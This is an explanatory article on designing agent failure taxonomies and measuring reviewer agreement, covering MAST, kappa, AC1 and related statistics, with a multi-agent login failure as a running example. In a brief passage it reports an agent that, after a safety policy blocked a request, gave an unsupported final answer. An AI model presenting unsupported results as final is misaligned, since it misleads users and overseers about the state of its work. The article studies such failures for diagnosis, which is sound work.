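# Building agent failure taxonomies that different reviewers apply consistently

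## What a failure taxonomy is and where reviewers disagree

A failure taxonomy is a defined set of categories for what went wrong when an AI agent failed at a task. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Several agents can also work on a task together by sending each other messages. The full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results, is called a trace (or trajectory, by some researchers). A reviewer, either a person or another language model, reads the trace of a failed run and assigns the failure to a category such as "premature termination" or "incorrect verification".

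Developers build failure taxonomies because a success rate doesn't show why an agent fails. An agent that fails 40 of 100 tasks might be stopping too early or misreading its instructions, and those problems need different fixes. Counts by category show which fix would help most, provided that reviewers apply the categories in the same way. To help them do so, a codebook defines each category and gives examples, exclusions and rules for doubtful cases. Without one, reviewers have only the category names, which they can interpret differently.

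In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies have adopted. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. They developed it from about 150 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and every expert spent over 20 hours reading them. One of the traces they print is short enough to follow in full but surprisingly hard to label.

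### The login that kept failing

The run takes place in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday services such as a shop, a music player and e-mail. A supervisor agent receives the user's task and holds the user's passwords and contact details. Each of the other agents specialises in one service and has its documentation. The team has to log in to the phone service, which requires a phone number as the username. The phone agent asks for correct credentials but doesn't mention this format, and the supervisor doesn't ask about it. The login fails on the first try and again on the retry, so the team fails the task.

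Cemri and colleagues label the run "information withholding", which they define as an agent failing to share important data it has that could affect other agents' decisions. The label fits because the phone agent had the documentation and the supervisor needed what was in it. But another MAST label, "fail to ask for clarification", fits the supervisor just as well, because it covers an agent that faces unclear or incomplete data and does not request more.

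The service agents in this setup had instructions to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it. The phone agent needed a phone number and made a vague request for credentials, so one could argue that the phone agent was the one that failed to ask. Both labels would then describe the same message from the same agent.

The boundary looks even less clear in a second AppWorld run from the same paper. A Spotify agent asks the supervisor for an access token, the supervisor looks up the account passwords, and the team ends up using a password as the token. Cemri and colleagues classify this run as "fail to ask for clarification". The Spotify agent did at least name what it needed, but a reviewer with only the two definitions would struggle to explain why the two runs belong in different categories.

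### Four things to disagree about

Two reviewers who reach different results for the login run may disagree on whether a failure occurred, at which step it occurred, which category it belongs to, or which category is primary when several apply. These are separate disagreements, and a rule that settles one may not settle the others.

It is easy to tell here that the run as a whole failed, because the agents never got in. Reviewers generally agree on this kind of judgment. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop applications, a second annotator independently judged 30% of the runs from three agents. Agreement on whether a run had completed its task was between 0.77 and 0.88 on kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

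What counts as a failure is much less clear at the level of single steps. For example, a first rejected login could be an error or a reasonable first try. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) treats the first unsuccessful attempt as legitimate exploration when an agent searches with several keywords in turn. If the same rule covered logins, errors would count only from the second rejected attempt. Without such a rule, one reviewer will count an error where another sees none. The study also leaves out runs that failed only because of an infrastructure fault. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every wrong step in 50 failed traces. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.54, even though they had to tie each error to explicit evidence and remarks such as "the agent seems off-track" did not qualify.

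Conversely, reviewers can give a failure label to a run that arguably did not fail. Cemri and colleagues define failure as not achieving the task's objectives, yet they label one mathematics run "unaware of termination conditions" even though they say its solution is correct. In that run, an agent recognises that the problem lacks the information needed to solve it, and its partner keeps telling it to continue. The label may well be useful to a developer, but a codebook needs a rule on whether clumsy success counts as failure, or reviewers will each decide for themselves.

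Reviewers may also disagree about where the failure occurred. In the login run, they could choose the message that left out the format, the first rejected login, or the point after that rejection when the supervisor could have asked. *AgentRx* (2026) defines the critical failure step as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. Qi and colleagues use a counterfactual definition, choosing the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success if the rest of the run had gone properly. Both definitions probably select the phone agent's omission, but they also require the reviewer to imagine a run that never happened. The annotators in Qi and colleagues' study did not rerun anything to check. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* avoids part of this difficulty by having annotators mark the root-cause step and the first visible step separately,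 so reviewers can be right whether they pick the omission or the rejected login.

Reviewers agree fairly well on which step in a long trace was critical, even though they have many wrong steps to choose from. The 50 traces that Qi and colleagues examined contained 381 local errors, or between seven and eight per run, but only one per run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators working independently all named the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two of them agreed in 96%.

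Identifying the critical step is easier than identifying what went wrong there. Qi and colleagues measured the two separately on a larger set of runs, with three annotators per run. The runs came from τ²-Bench, where agents handle airline and retail customers, and SWE-Bench Pro, where they work on long programming tasks. For each critical step, the annotators also recorded the phase of the agent's work (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification) and whether the error conflicted with the task instructions, earlier events in the run, or something in the step itself.

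| What the annotators labelled | Kappa, customer-service runs | Kappa, programming runs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical step | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Phase of the agent's work | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Category of conflict | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The figures for the critical step probably overstate agreement somewhat. All annotators saw suggestions from three language models before they decided, which may have made their choices more alike. The programming figures also cover only 86 of the original 110 runs, because the team dropped those on which no two annotators chose the same step. The low agreement on category is harder to explain away. There were only three categories, nearly all the errors fell into two of them, and annotators who had agreed on the exact step still disagreed about which kind of conflict it was.

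Other taxonomies show the same weakness. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, three graduate students labelled 50 traces using the complete definitions and rules. They matched the benchmark's final labels 80% to 88% of the time for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time for the failure mode, meaning what the agent did wrong. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem very close to the login problem in TRAIL, a set of 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. Two of TRAIL's categories overlap, and annotators had applied both to the same stretch of a trace on the same evidence, so each category's count depends on how the annotator reads the definitions.

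One way to avoid choosing between categories is multi-label coding, which lets a trace have several. MAST permits this, and Cemri and colleagues show a run labelled with both "disobey role specification" and "information withholding". A reviewer could likewise give the login run both of its labels. But people who plan repairs usually want to know the main problem, so someone still has to choose a primary category. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, gives every failed run as many MAST labels as apply plus exactly one primary label, and bases its main analysis on the primary labels. The annotators in *Repair or Resample?* also assigned every category that applied and then picked a primary one. With only four categories, condensed from MAST, and joint practice beforehand, they reached a kappa of 0.62 for the primary category.

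The definitions alone probably won't help a reviewer choose between withholding and failure to ask in the login run. A reviewer who ranks causes by time will choose withholding, because the omission came first, while one who looks for the last good chance to save the run will choose the failure to ask, because the supervisor could have asked after every rejection. The annotation procedure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) requires a similar decision about blame. Three experts had to name the single agent mainly responsible, along with the step and the reason, and they discussed uncertain cases until they agreed.

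### What a count can hide

Suppose a reviewer files 20 of 100 failed runs, all like the login run, under "information withholding". The team ships a new version of the agent, and a colleague takes over the reviewing. The next batch contains 20 more such runs, but the colleague files them under "fail to ask for clarification". The withholding count drops by 20 and the team credits the new version, even though the agent has not changed in this respect.

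Disagreement between reviewers can especially distort the counts of rare categories. In the MAST data, "information withholding" makes up 0.85% of the recorded failures and "fail to ask for clarification" makes up 6.8%. If reviewers relabeled one in ten of the clarification cases as withholding, the withholding count would nearly double.

Published conclusions depend on this boundary. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) compares conversations between agents before and after training, using MAST with a language model as the reviewer. After training, agents went ahead without clarification less often, but information withholding barely changed, from 18.5% of conversations to 18.7%. The paper concludes that training improved some ways of using information and not others. The reviewing model and its prompt stayed the same, so a change of reviewer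 cannot explain the result. But a reviewer who drew the boundary elsewhere might have found that withholding fell too.

The label also affects which agent's instructions a developer changes. If the failure is labeled "information withholding", the developer would tell the phone agent to state the format it needs. If it is labeled "fail to ask for clarification", the developer would tell the supervisor to ask about a rejected login before trying again.

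### Older fields with the same problem

Software engineers and patient-safety researchers have sorted failures into categories for decades, often with many people assigning the categories, and have studied the errors those people make. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) described IBM's scheme for classifying software defects. They warned that classification is open to error and confusion because people do it, and advised keeping the classes few and clearly distinct.

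In health care, *Patient safety in prisons* (McFadzean, Davies and colleagues, 2023) screened 4,112 incident reports from English prisons, using categories that the same group had developed from more than 70,000 earlier reports. Two trained coders recorded only what a report stated explicitly, and they coded 20% of the reports twice to check their agreement. Kappa was 0.89 on whether a report belonged in the study and 0.82 on the primary type of incident, well above the 0.62 for primary categories in *Repair or Resample?*. The comparison is loose because an incident report is usually a few sentences from someone who has already decided what went wrong, while a reviewer of an agent's trace has to work that out from thousands of lines.

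### Agreement and correctness

All the figures so far concern reliability, which is how consistently reviewers give the same label to the same case. Validity is separate, and means that the label is right and useful for its purpose. Under a rule such as "always blame the agent that sent the first faulty message", reviewers of the login run would all write "information withholding", but their agreement wouldn't show whether the phone agent was the best thing to repair.

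Chillarege and colleagues advised against asking programmers where the problems in a product lie. The answers, they wrote, make "good opinion surveys" but do not measure the development process. Programmers on one team might agree completely and still be wrong. So the IBM scheme records the kind of correction the programmer has just made, which is much closer to an observation. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be to change the phone agent's instructions and run the task again. If the login then works, the label blaming the phone agent has led to a fix. Changing the supervisor might also work, in which case both labels were useful and choosing between them mattered less than it seemed.

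Unreliable labels still undermine validity. When two reviewers put the same run in different categories, a developer can't tell from the counts which fix to try first.

In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (2026), Jabin argued that better definitions cannot fully solve this problem. Categories settle in advance what counts as an incident and where its cause is supposed to lie, and finer categories shift those limits without removing them. For example, hospital staff may record a duplicate medication order in the computer system as a medication incident or a technology incident, but neither label captures how the software, the workflow and the people combined to produce it. The two labels for the login run leave a similar gap. Either one would lead a developer to look at the agents' instructions, though a login error that stated the expected format might have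 prevented the problem for both agents.

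## How agreement between reviewers is measured

Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 100 traces and decide separately whether the category "fail to ask for clarification" applies to each one. Both answer yes for 20 traces and no for 60. A alone answers yes for 10 traces, and B alone for another 10. Their raw agreement, the share of traces on which their answers match, is 80 out of 100, or 0.80.

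Some of those matches would occur even if nobody looked at the traces. A and B each answered yes 30% of the time. If they scattered their answers at random at that rate, both would say yes to 9% of the traces (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would match on 58%. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used agreement score, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. For these two reviewers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Their agreement exceeded chance by 22 percentage points, out of a possible 42. A kappa below zero means that reviewers agreed less often than expected by chance.

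Chance agreement can also be defined by assuming that a guessing reviewer picks each category equally often. Pe for a yes/no question is then 0.50, and the score rises to 0.60. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, considered both this definition and the one kappa uses when they studied inspectors who sorted software defects with a version of ODC. They preferred kappa because inspectors probably have a prior tendency to use some categories more than others.

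Kappa can be higher for a pair of reviewers whose yes counts differ more. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an example in which two pairs of reviewers each agree on 60 of 100 cases. In the first pair, the reviewers say yes 60 and 70 times, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they say yes 60 and 30 times, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair scores higher because its expected chance agreement is lower, at 46% of cases compared with 54% for the first. Developers choose repairs by counts, so they need to see each reviewer's count for a category as well as the kappa.

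### Rare categories

Now suppose A and B check the same 100 traces for "information withholding", which is much rarer. Both say yes to 2 traces, each says yes alone to 3, and both say no to 92. Raw agreement rises to 0.94. Each reviewer says yes only 5% of the time, so random answers at that rate would match on 90.5% of traces, almost always because both are no. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37, which is lower than before even though the reviewers agree on more traces.

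This is the prevalence effect, and it appears in current agent studies. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators judging whether runs had completed their tasks agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs and 97.7% of another's, but kappa was lower for the first agent (0.86) than for the second (0.88). Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.90 for the first agent and 0.81 for the second, so the first agent's runs must have been split less evenly between completed and failed.

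Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect in kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats it as at least partly a defect, and reports raw agreement next to the corrected scores because a very common answer can lower those scores even when judges usually match. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, cite a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to achieve when the cases are nearly all alike. The example supports that reply. At least one reviewer saw withholding in eight traces, but both saw it in only two. That should worry anyone who plans to act on the withholding count, however many traces both reviewers correctly passed over.

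The best-known alternative is AC1, which Gwet (2008) proposed in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Kappa's chance term treats every answer as if it could have been random. Gwet assumes instead that reviewers guess only on some cases and are certain about the rest. When at least one of them guesses on a yes/no question, they match half the time. The share of cases with guessing is unknown, so he estimates it from how evenly the answers split, on the reasoning that guessing pushes answers towards half yes and half no. If p is the average share of yes answers, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), and half of that gives the chance term:

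AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2p(1 − p)

For the withholding example, p is 0.05 and Pe is only 0.095, so AC1 is 0.93.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two random reviewers would disagree. As a category becomes rarer, this term shrinks and AC1 rises for the same raw agreement, even though agreeing by chance has become easier. AC1 can also be high when the reviewers' answers are unrelated. In one of their examples, two reviewers each say yes to 90% of cases and never agree on a no. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

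In Gwet's motivating example, two raters agree on 118 of 125 cases, and all 118 agreements are on "yes". In each of the other seven cases, only one rater said "no". A close relative of kappa is slightly negative for these data, which Gwet considers absurd because one would expect 94% agreement to mean high reliability. But the example can also be used to argue against him, because if "no" were the failure category, the data would contain no evidence that the raters could recognise it consistently.

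A simpler remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the two reviewers' combined total of yeses. For withholding, that is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Agreement on no, calculated the same way, is 0.97. The table compares these measures, and its last column gives the expected results for two reviewers who answer at random and say yes 5% of the time.

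| | Common category | Rare category | Rare category, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Only A yes | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Only B yes | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Both no | 60 | 92 | 90.25 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Agreement on no | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

AC1 is nearly the same for the real reviewers of the rare category as for the random ones, which seems to disqualify it here. Agreement on yes differs clearly between the two groups, but it isn't corrected for chance and needs a companion figure. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report several measures together, and they recommend a different single score. For a failure taxonomy, though, it is probably better to publish the four counts for each category, since readers can calculate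 any of these scores from them.

### More reviewers and more labels

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more by counting the pairs of reviewers who agree. If two of three reviewers label the login run "information withholding" and the third chooses "fail to ask for clarification", one of the three pairs agrees and the trace scores 1/3. Po is the average of these scores over all traces. Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the labels. Because Pe pools the reviewers' labels, Fleiss' kappa, unlike Cohen's, ignores differences between individual reviewers' habits.

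Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the common category above, it is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of reviewers, handles missing labels and lets the user decide how far apart two labels are. For example, a team could count a mix-up between two failure modes in the same MAST group as half a disagreement and a mix-up across groups as a full one. However, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, warns that the interpretation of alpha can change with the distances chosen.

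Multi-label coding complicates measurement because two reviewers can partly agree. Suppose A labels a run "disobey role specification" and "information withholding", and B gives it only the second label. An exact-match rule counts this as disagreement. Proportional overlap gives a score of 0.5, because they share one of the two labels that either of them used. If each of MAST's 14 failure modes is treated as a separate yes/no question, they match on 13 of the 14.

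The third option is badly misleading without a correction for chance. If A chose only "information withholding" and B chose only "fail to ask for clarification", they would still match on 12 of the 14 questions, or 86%, with no label in common. Most of the matches are failure modes that neither reviewer considered. Moons and Vandervieren therefore calculate Po and Pe for each category and combine them:

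kappa = sum of (Po − Pe) over all categories / sum of (1 − Pe) over all categories

A category that nobody uses has a Po and a Pe of 1 and adds nothing to either sum, so a team can't raise its score by adding unused categories to the codebook. A category that every reviewer applies to every trace also adds nothing, which is a drawback because the reviewers' perfect agreement on it earns no credit. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a similar framework and relates it to Krippendorff's alpha, measuring the distance between two sets of labels as the number of yes/no answers on which they differ. With this distance, the overall score breaks down exactly into one coefficient for each label.

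Taxonomies with levels need one more adjustment. If reviewer A files a run under MAST's system design group and reviewer B files it under misalignment between agents, A could not choose a failure mode from B's group. Treating that as a further disagreement would count the same disagreement twice. Moons and Vandervieren count a subcategory only for reviewers who selected its parent, and give less weight to subcategories that few reviewers could choose. They also describe an older method by Kraemer for reviewers who rank their labels. It would suit a codebook with a primary category, because it gives partial credit when two reviewers choose the same two labels in opposite order.

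### Agreement on a step

Kappa ignores the order of steps, which matters when reviewers are identifying the critical step in a sequence. A disagreement between steps 12 and 13 counts as much as one between steps 12 and 50. Kappa's correction for chance agreement also has very little effect here. If the critical step were equally likely to be any of 30, random answers would match about 3% of the time, and kappa would be nearly the same as raw agreement. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.78 for the earliest decisive error step, but that figure doesn't show how far apart the reviewers' answers were when they disagreed.

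Counting matches at several tolerances is more informative than using only one. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact matches, matches within one step and matches within three. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, labelled 40 traces, ten of which were successful runs included as decoys. They matched exactly on 19, within one step on 21 and within three on 23. Allowing a gap of up to three steps added only four matches, so few of the disagreements were small. On the other 17 traces, the models chose steps more than three apart or disagreed about whether there was a mistake at all.

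The direction of a disagreement can also matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two labels, the origin and the decisive step, on 88 failed runs. The origin is the earliest point at which the run's state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The decisive step is the step that, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. An origin before the decisive step is consistent with it, so the study counts only a later origin as a real disagreement. An exact-match score would have counted both an earlier and a later origin as disagreements.

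### Weak categories behind a good average

A single score for the whole codebook can hide a category that reviewers can't apply consistently. If the codebook contained only the two example categories above, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.37, the plain average would be 0.45. The combined formula would give 0.50, closer to the common category's kappa, because that category accounts for 82% of the denominator. With ten common categories, the weak one would barely affect the combined score. Moons and Vandervieren prefer the combined formula, partly because the average can't be calculated when a category goes unused, but they also advise checking the kappa of every category.

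The overall score also doesn't show which categories reviewers confuse with each other. The full cross-table does, with A's labels in the rows and B's in the columns. El Emam and Wieczorek found from theirs that inspectors often mixed up "data" and "assignment" defects, and the developers confirmed that the two were hard to tell apart. Merging the two categories raised kappa from 0.66 to 0.73 in one set of defects and left it at 0.82 in the other.

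Merging categories like this always loses information. In *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, Poesio and Vieira asked people to classify phrases beginning with "the" in newspaper articles. Agreement was 0.63 with detailed schemes and 0.76 with a two-class scheme, but the two-class scheme could not express most of the distinctions that linguists had drawn. If an agent developer merged "information withholding" with "fail to ask for clarification", reviewers would have one less source of disagreement, but their labels would no longer show which agent's instructions to change. The merger makes sense only if the same repair would fix both failures.

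### How many traces are enough

Agreement scores are estimated from samples, often small ones, so a different sample could give a different score. For the common category, A and B's kappa of 0.52 on 100 traces has a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.71. With the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.19 to 0.86 for 30 traces and about 0.43 to 0.62 for 400.

The uncertainty is much greater for a rare category. Even with 100 traces, the interval around 0.37 extends from about zero to above 0.7, because the score depends on the eight traces where anyone said yes. If B had also said yes to one of the three traces that only A had marked, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52. It is therefore better to collect more cases before rewriting a definition on the basis of a low kappa. *Counting on Consensus* calls it essential to report confidence intervals with agreement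 scores.

A practical way to get such an interval is to resample the traces. This means drawing 100 traces at random from the original 100, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The next step is to calculate kappa for the new set, then repeat the whole process a few thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting kappa values.

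Resampling must draw whole traces, each with all its labels, because labels within a trace are not independent. A reviewer who misreads the task at the start will probably differ from a colleague at several later steps. If 50 traces carry eight labels each, and labels within a trace correlate at 0.3, the 400 labels contain about as much information as 129 independent ones. Resampling the labels one by one would treat all 400 as independent and make the confidence interval much too narrow.

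Resampling can fail for very small categories. *Classification of code updates*, a July 2026 post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reanalyses a study in which two people sorted 215 changes to Linux into four categories, with a kappa of 0.805. Both people put the same two changes, and no others, in the "adaptive" category. Their agreement on it was perfect, but two cases are too few to tell whether reviewers can apply the definition consistently. About 13% of resamples would contain neither change, leaving kappa for the category undefined.

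Even a narrow confidence interval usually covers only uncertainty about the cases. Shape of Code also reports on five people who classified defect reports by their impact on the customer, one of the attributes in ODC. The post uses Conger's kappa, a version for several reviewers that accounts for how often each one uses each category. The 95% intervals were 0.26 to 0.29 for 962 defects and 0.28 to 0.33 for 675. These intervals estimate precisely how poorly those five agreed, but five people who knew the products better might have agreed more. Gwet points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) that most agreement studies are meant to apply to other raters too, while the usual formulas account only for the sampling of cases. A team that wants to know whether a new colleague could use its codebook has to test it with some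 new colleagues, because having the same two reviewers label more traces won't show this.

### Accepting a label and choosing one

The same formula can measure different things, depending on the reviewers' task. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in applications built from many small connected services, called microservices. In one part of the study, an annotator helped by a language model proposed failure-mode labels for the traces. Two reviewers separately accepted or rejected each of 180 proposed labels, and a senior author settled the disagreements. The reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.53.

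The two figures are consistent with each other. The reviewers must have both accepted 172 labels, both rejected 3 and disagreed on 5, so they agreed on 175 out of 180, or 97.2%. But each accepted about 97% of the labels, so if they had answered at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 94%. Kappa is therefore (0.972 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941), or 0.53. This estimate depends on the eight labels that at least one reviewer rejected, and with so few, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9.

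So the percentage agreement is high because the reviewers accepted most labels. The kappa, which reflects how consistently they spotted bad labels, is less reassuring. Lu and colleagues report that 95.6% of the labels (172 of 180) stood after adjudication, so the senior author apparently rejected all five disputed labels. If so, one of the two reviewers had accepted a bad label in each of those five cases.

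Neither figure shows whether the reviewers would have chosen the same labels themselves. In the login run, two labels fit, so both reviewers could have accepted whichever one the annotator proposed. Their agreement would have been perfect either way, but only the annotator would have chosen between the two labels. A reviewer who starts from a blank form has to make that choice. A proposed label also draws the reviewer's attention to the evidence for it, and rejecting it takes more effort than accepting it.

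Accept-or-reject review is still useful for quality control, although it doesn't test the codebook. Here it caught eight doubtful labels with a fraction of the work of coding everything twice.

Lu and colleagues did test theirs in another part of the study. Two authors separately coded 154 failed traces from a fixed codebook and gave identical sets of codes to 144 of them, or 93.5%. Exact agreement on whole sets is a strict standard, so this is much stronger evidence than the 97.2%. But the same two authors had developed the codebook together by reading failed traces, so they could rely on a shared understanding that may not be written down. Outsiders would probably agree less often.

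### Cases left out of the calculation

An agreement score also depends on which cases go into it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied silent failures in which an agent's code passes the functional checks but contains a security weakness. Automatic checks flagged candidates, and reviewers judged whether each was a true failure, a partial one or a false alarm. They also categorized each failure by whether the agent omitted a necessary protection, added an inadequate one or introduced a new weakness.

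Two authors coded 35 candidates independently. Kappa was 0.63 for the first decision and 0.66 for the category. The category score covers only 29 candidates because Bai and colleagues dropped the six that both reviewers had called false alarms, which have no category. They kept the five that only one reviewer had called a false alarm and counted each as a disagreement about the category. The calculation therefore included the reviewers' disagreements about false alarms but left out their agreements.

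Bai and colleagues print the full cross-tables, so one can recalculate the score in other ways:

| Candidates included | Number | Matches | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with "false alarm" as a fourth category | 35 | 28 | 0.73 |
| All except those both reviewers rejected (as published) | 29 | 22 | 0.66 |
| Only those both reviewers accepted | 24 | 22 | 0.88 |

The three scores measure different things. The 0.73 shows how often the reviewers reached the same final result, including rejections. The 0.88 shows how well they could tell the three categories apart once they agreed that there was a failure. The published 0.66 is harder to interpret, because five of its seven disagreements were about whether a failure existed. A team that took it as a measure of the categories might rewrite three reasonably good definitions and overlook the more pressing problem, which was the rule for what counts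 as a false alarm.

The highest score also needs some caution. The 24 candidates that both reviewers accepted were probably the clearer ones, so their categories may have been easier to choose. The same caution applies to the programming runs of Qi and colleagues, who left out the most disputed ones. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem because their main score combines both decisions, with a kappa of 0.71 on all 35 candidates. With a sample that small, however, its interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

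El Emam and Wieczorek estimated how much a similar gap mattered in their data. Their inspectors searched for defects separately, so only the defects both found had two labels, 99 of 432 in one set and 41 of 173 in the other. In the smaller set, documentation defects made up 66% of the doubly labelled cases but only 40% of all cases, so the kappa of 0.82 relied heavily on one type. The researchers simulated the missing labels 1,000 times, based on each inspector's habits. The average kappa fell to 0.76 in the smaller set and rose from 0.66 to 0.80 in the larger one, and kappa almost never dropped below 0.6 in either. Such a simulation can't replace real labels, but it shows whether the missing cases could overturn the result.

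### "Substantial" and "excellent"

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word, usually from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

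Other authors use different cutoffs. El Emam and Wieczorek call agreement inadequate below 0.4, good above 0.6 and excellent above 0.75. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of doctors reading scans of joint implants, reserves "excellent" for 0.80 and above. *TrajAudit* reports a kappa of 0.78 and calls it "substantial". That value would be excellent on El Emam and Wieczorek's scale for software inspection, but just below excellent on the scale in the scintigraphy study.

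The choice of score can matter even more than the choice of scale. For the rare category in the worked example, the same 100 pairs of answers would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1 because kappa and AC1 scores are not comparable. The scintigraphy study, however, applies its threshold to both.

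How high kappa needs to be depends on how a team will use the failure counts. A kappa of 0.5 may well be enough to show that one failure is ten times as common as another. It would be a poor basis for claiming that a new version of the agent reduced a failure from 12% of runs to 10%, because a change of reviewer could easily produce a difference of that size.

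## Choosing what the categories describe

Suppose a travel-booking agent loses the earlier part of its conversation and books the same flight twice. A reviewer using MAST could correctly label the run "step repetition", which describes the symptom in the trace, or "loss of conversation history", which describes its cause. Two reviewers who agree on what happened can still choose different primary categories because nobody has told them whether to label symptoms or causes.

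Other pairs of MAST categories overlap in similar ways. If a coding agent submits its work without running the tests, "premature termination" describes when the run ended and "no or incomplete verification" describes the work the agent skipped. If an agent keeps redoing a finished calculation, "step repetition" describes what the agent did and "unaware of termination conditions" describes what the agent failed to recognise.

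A category can describe at least five kinds of thing. The table shows how each would apply to the login run, in which the phone agent never said that the username had to be a phone number.

| What the category names | Possible label for the login run | What the reviewer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Repeated rejected login | What the trace shows |
| Cause | Username format missing from the request | Why the login failed |
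| Place | Phone agent's request for credentials | Which step or agent mattered most |
| Consequence | User's task not done | What the failure cost |
| Fix | State the format in the login error | Which change would have worked |

Newer taxonomies also mix mistakes with circumstances. Five of the nine categories in *AgentRx* describe mistakes by the agent: departing from its instructions or plan, inventing information, making an invalid tool call, misreading a tool's output, or planning for the wrong goal. The other four describe circumstances: the agent lacked information about what the user wanted, no suitable tool existed, a safety rule or access restriction blocked the agent, or a system was unreachable. A mistake and a circumstance can easily occur in the same run.

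In one such run, the agent directing a team planned as though a PDF had downloaded when it had not. Much later, a safety policy blocked a request and the agent gave an unsupported final answer. The human annotators chose "invention of new information", but the automated reviewer in *AgentRx* chose "guardrails triggered". The block did happen, and the automated label was wrong only because the codebook requires the category of the critical step and the block was a later effect.

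### Classifying a defect by its fix

Chillarege and colleagues avoided this kind of mixture by having every category in a list describe the same thing, namely the fix. In ODC, the programmer who corrects a software defect usually also chooses its type, according to what the correction involved. The programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. The 1992 version has eight types:

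| Defect type | What the programmer corrected |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, an external interface or a global data structure, requiring a formal design change |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as those that set initial values |
| Interface | The way a component exchanges information with other components or device drivers |
| Checking | Logic that failed to validate data before using it |
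| Timing/serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in libraries, version control or the management of changes |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | An inefficient or incorrect procedure that could be reworked without a design change |

The definitions refer to things a programmer can check. For example, "function" and "algorithm" could overlap, since both cover code that does the wrong thing. The programmer can tell them apart by asking whether the correction needed a formal design change.

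Chillarege and colleagues set two conditions for such a list. The necessary condition is that the types relate to the development process so that they explain how far the product has progressed. A function defect points to high-level design, even if someone finds it during the final system test, and a timing defect points to low-level design. If function defects are still common at the system test, the design probably needs another review. IBM saw this pattern in a pilot project.

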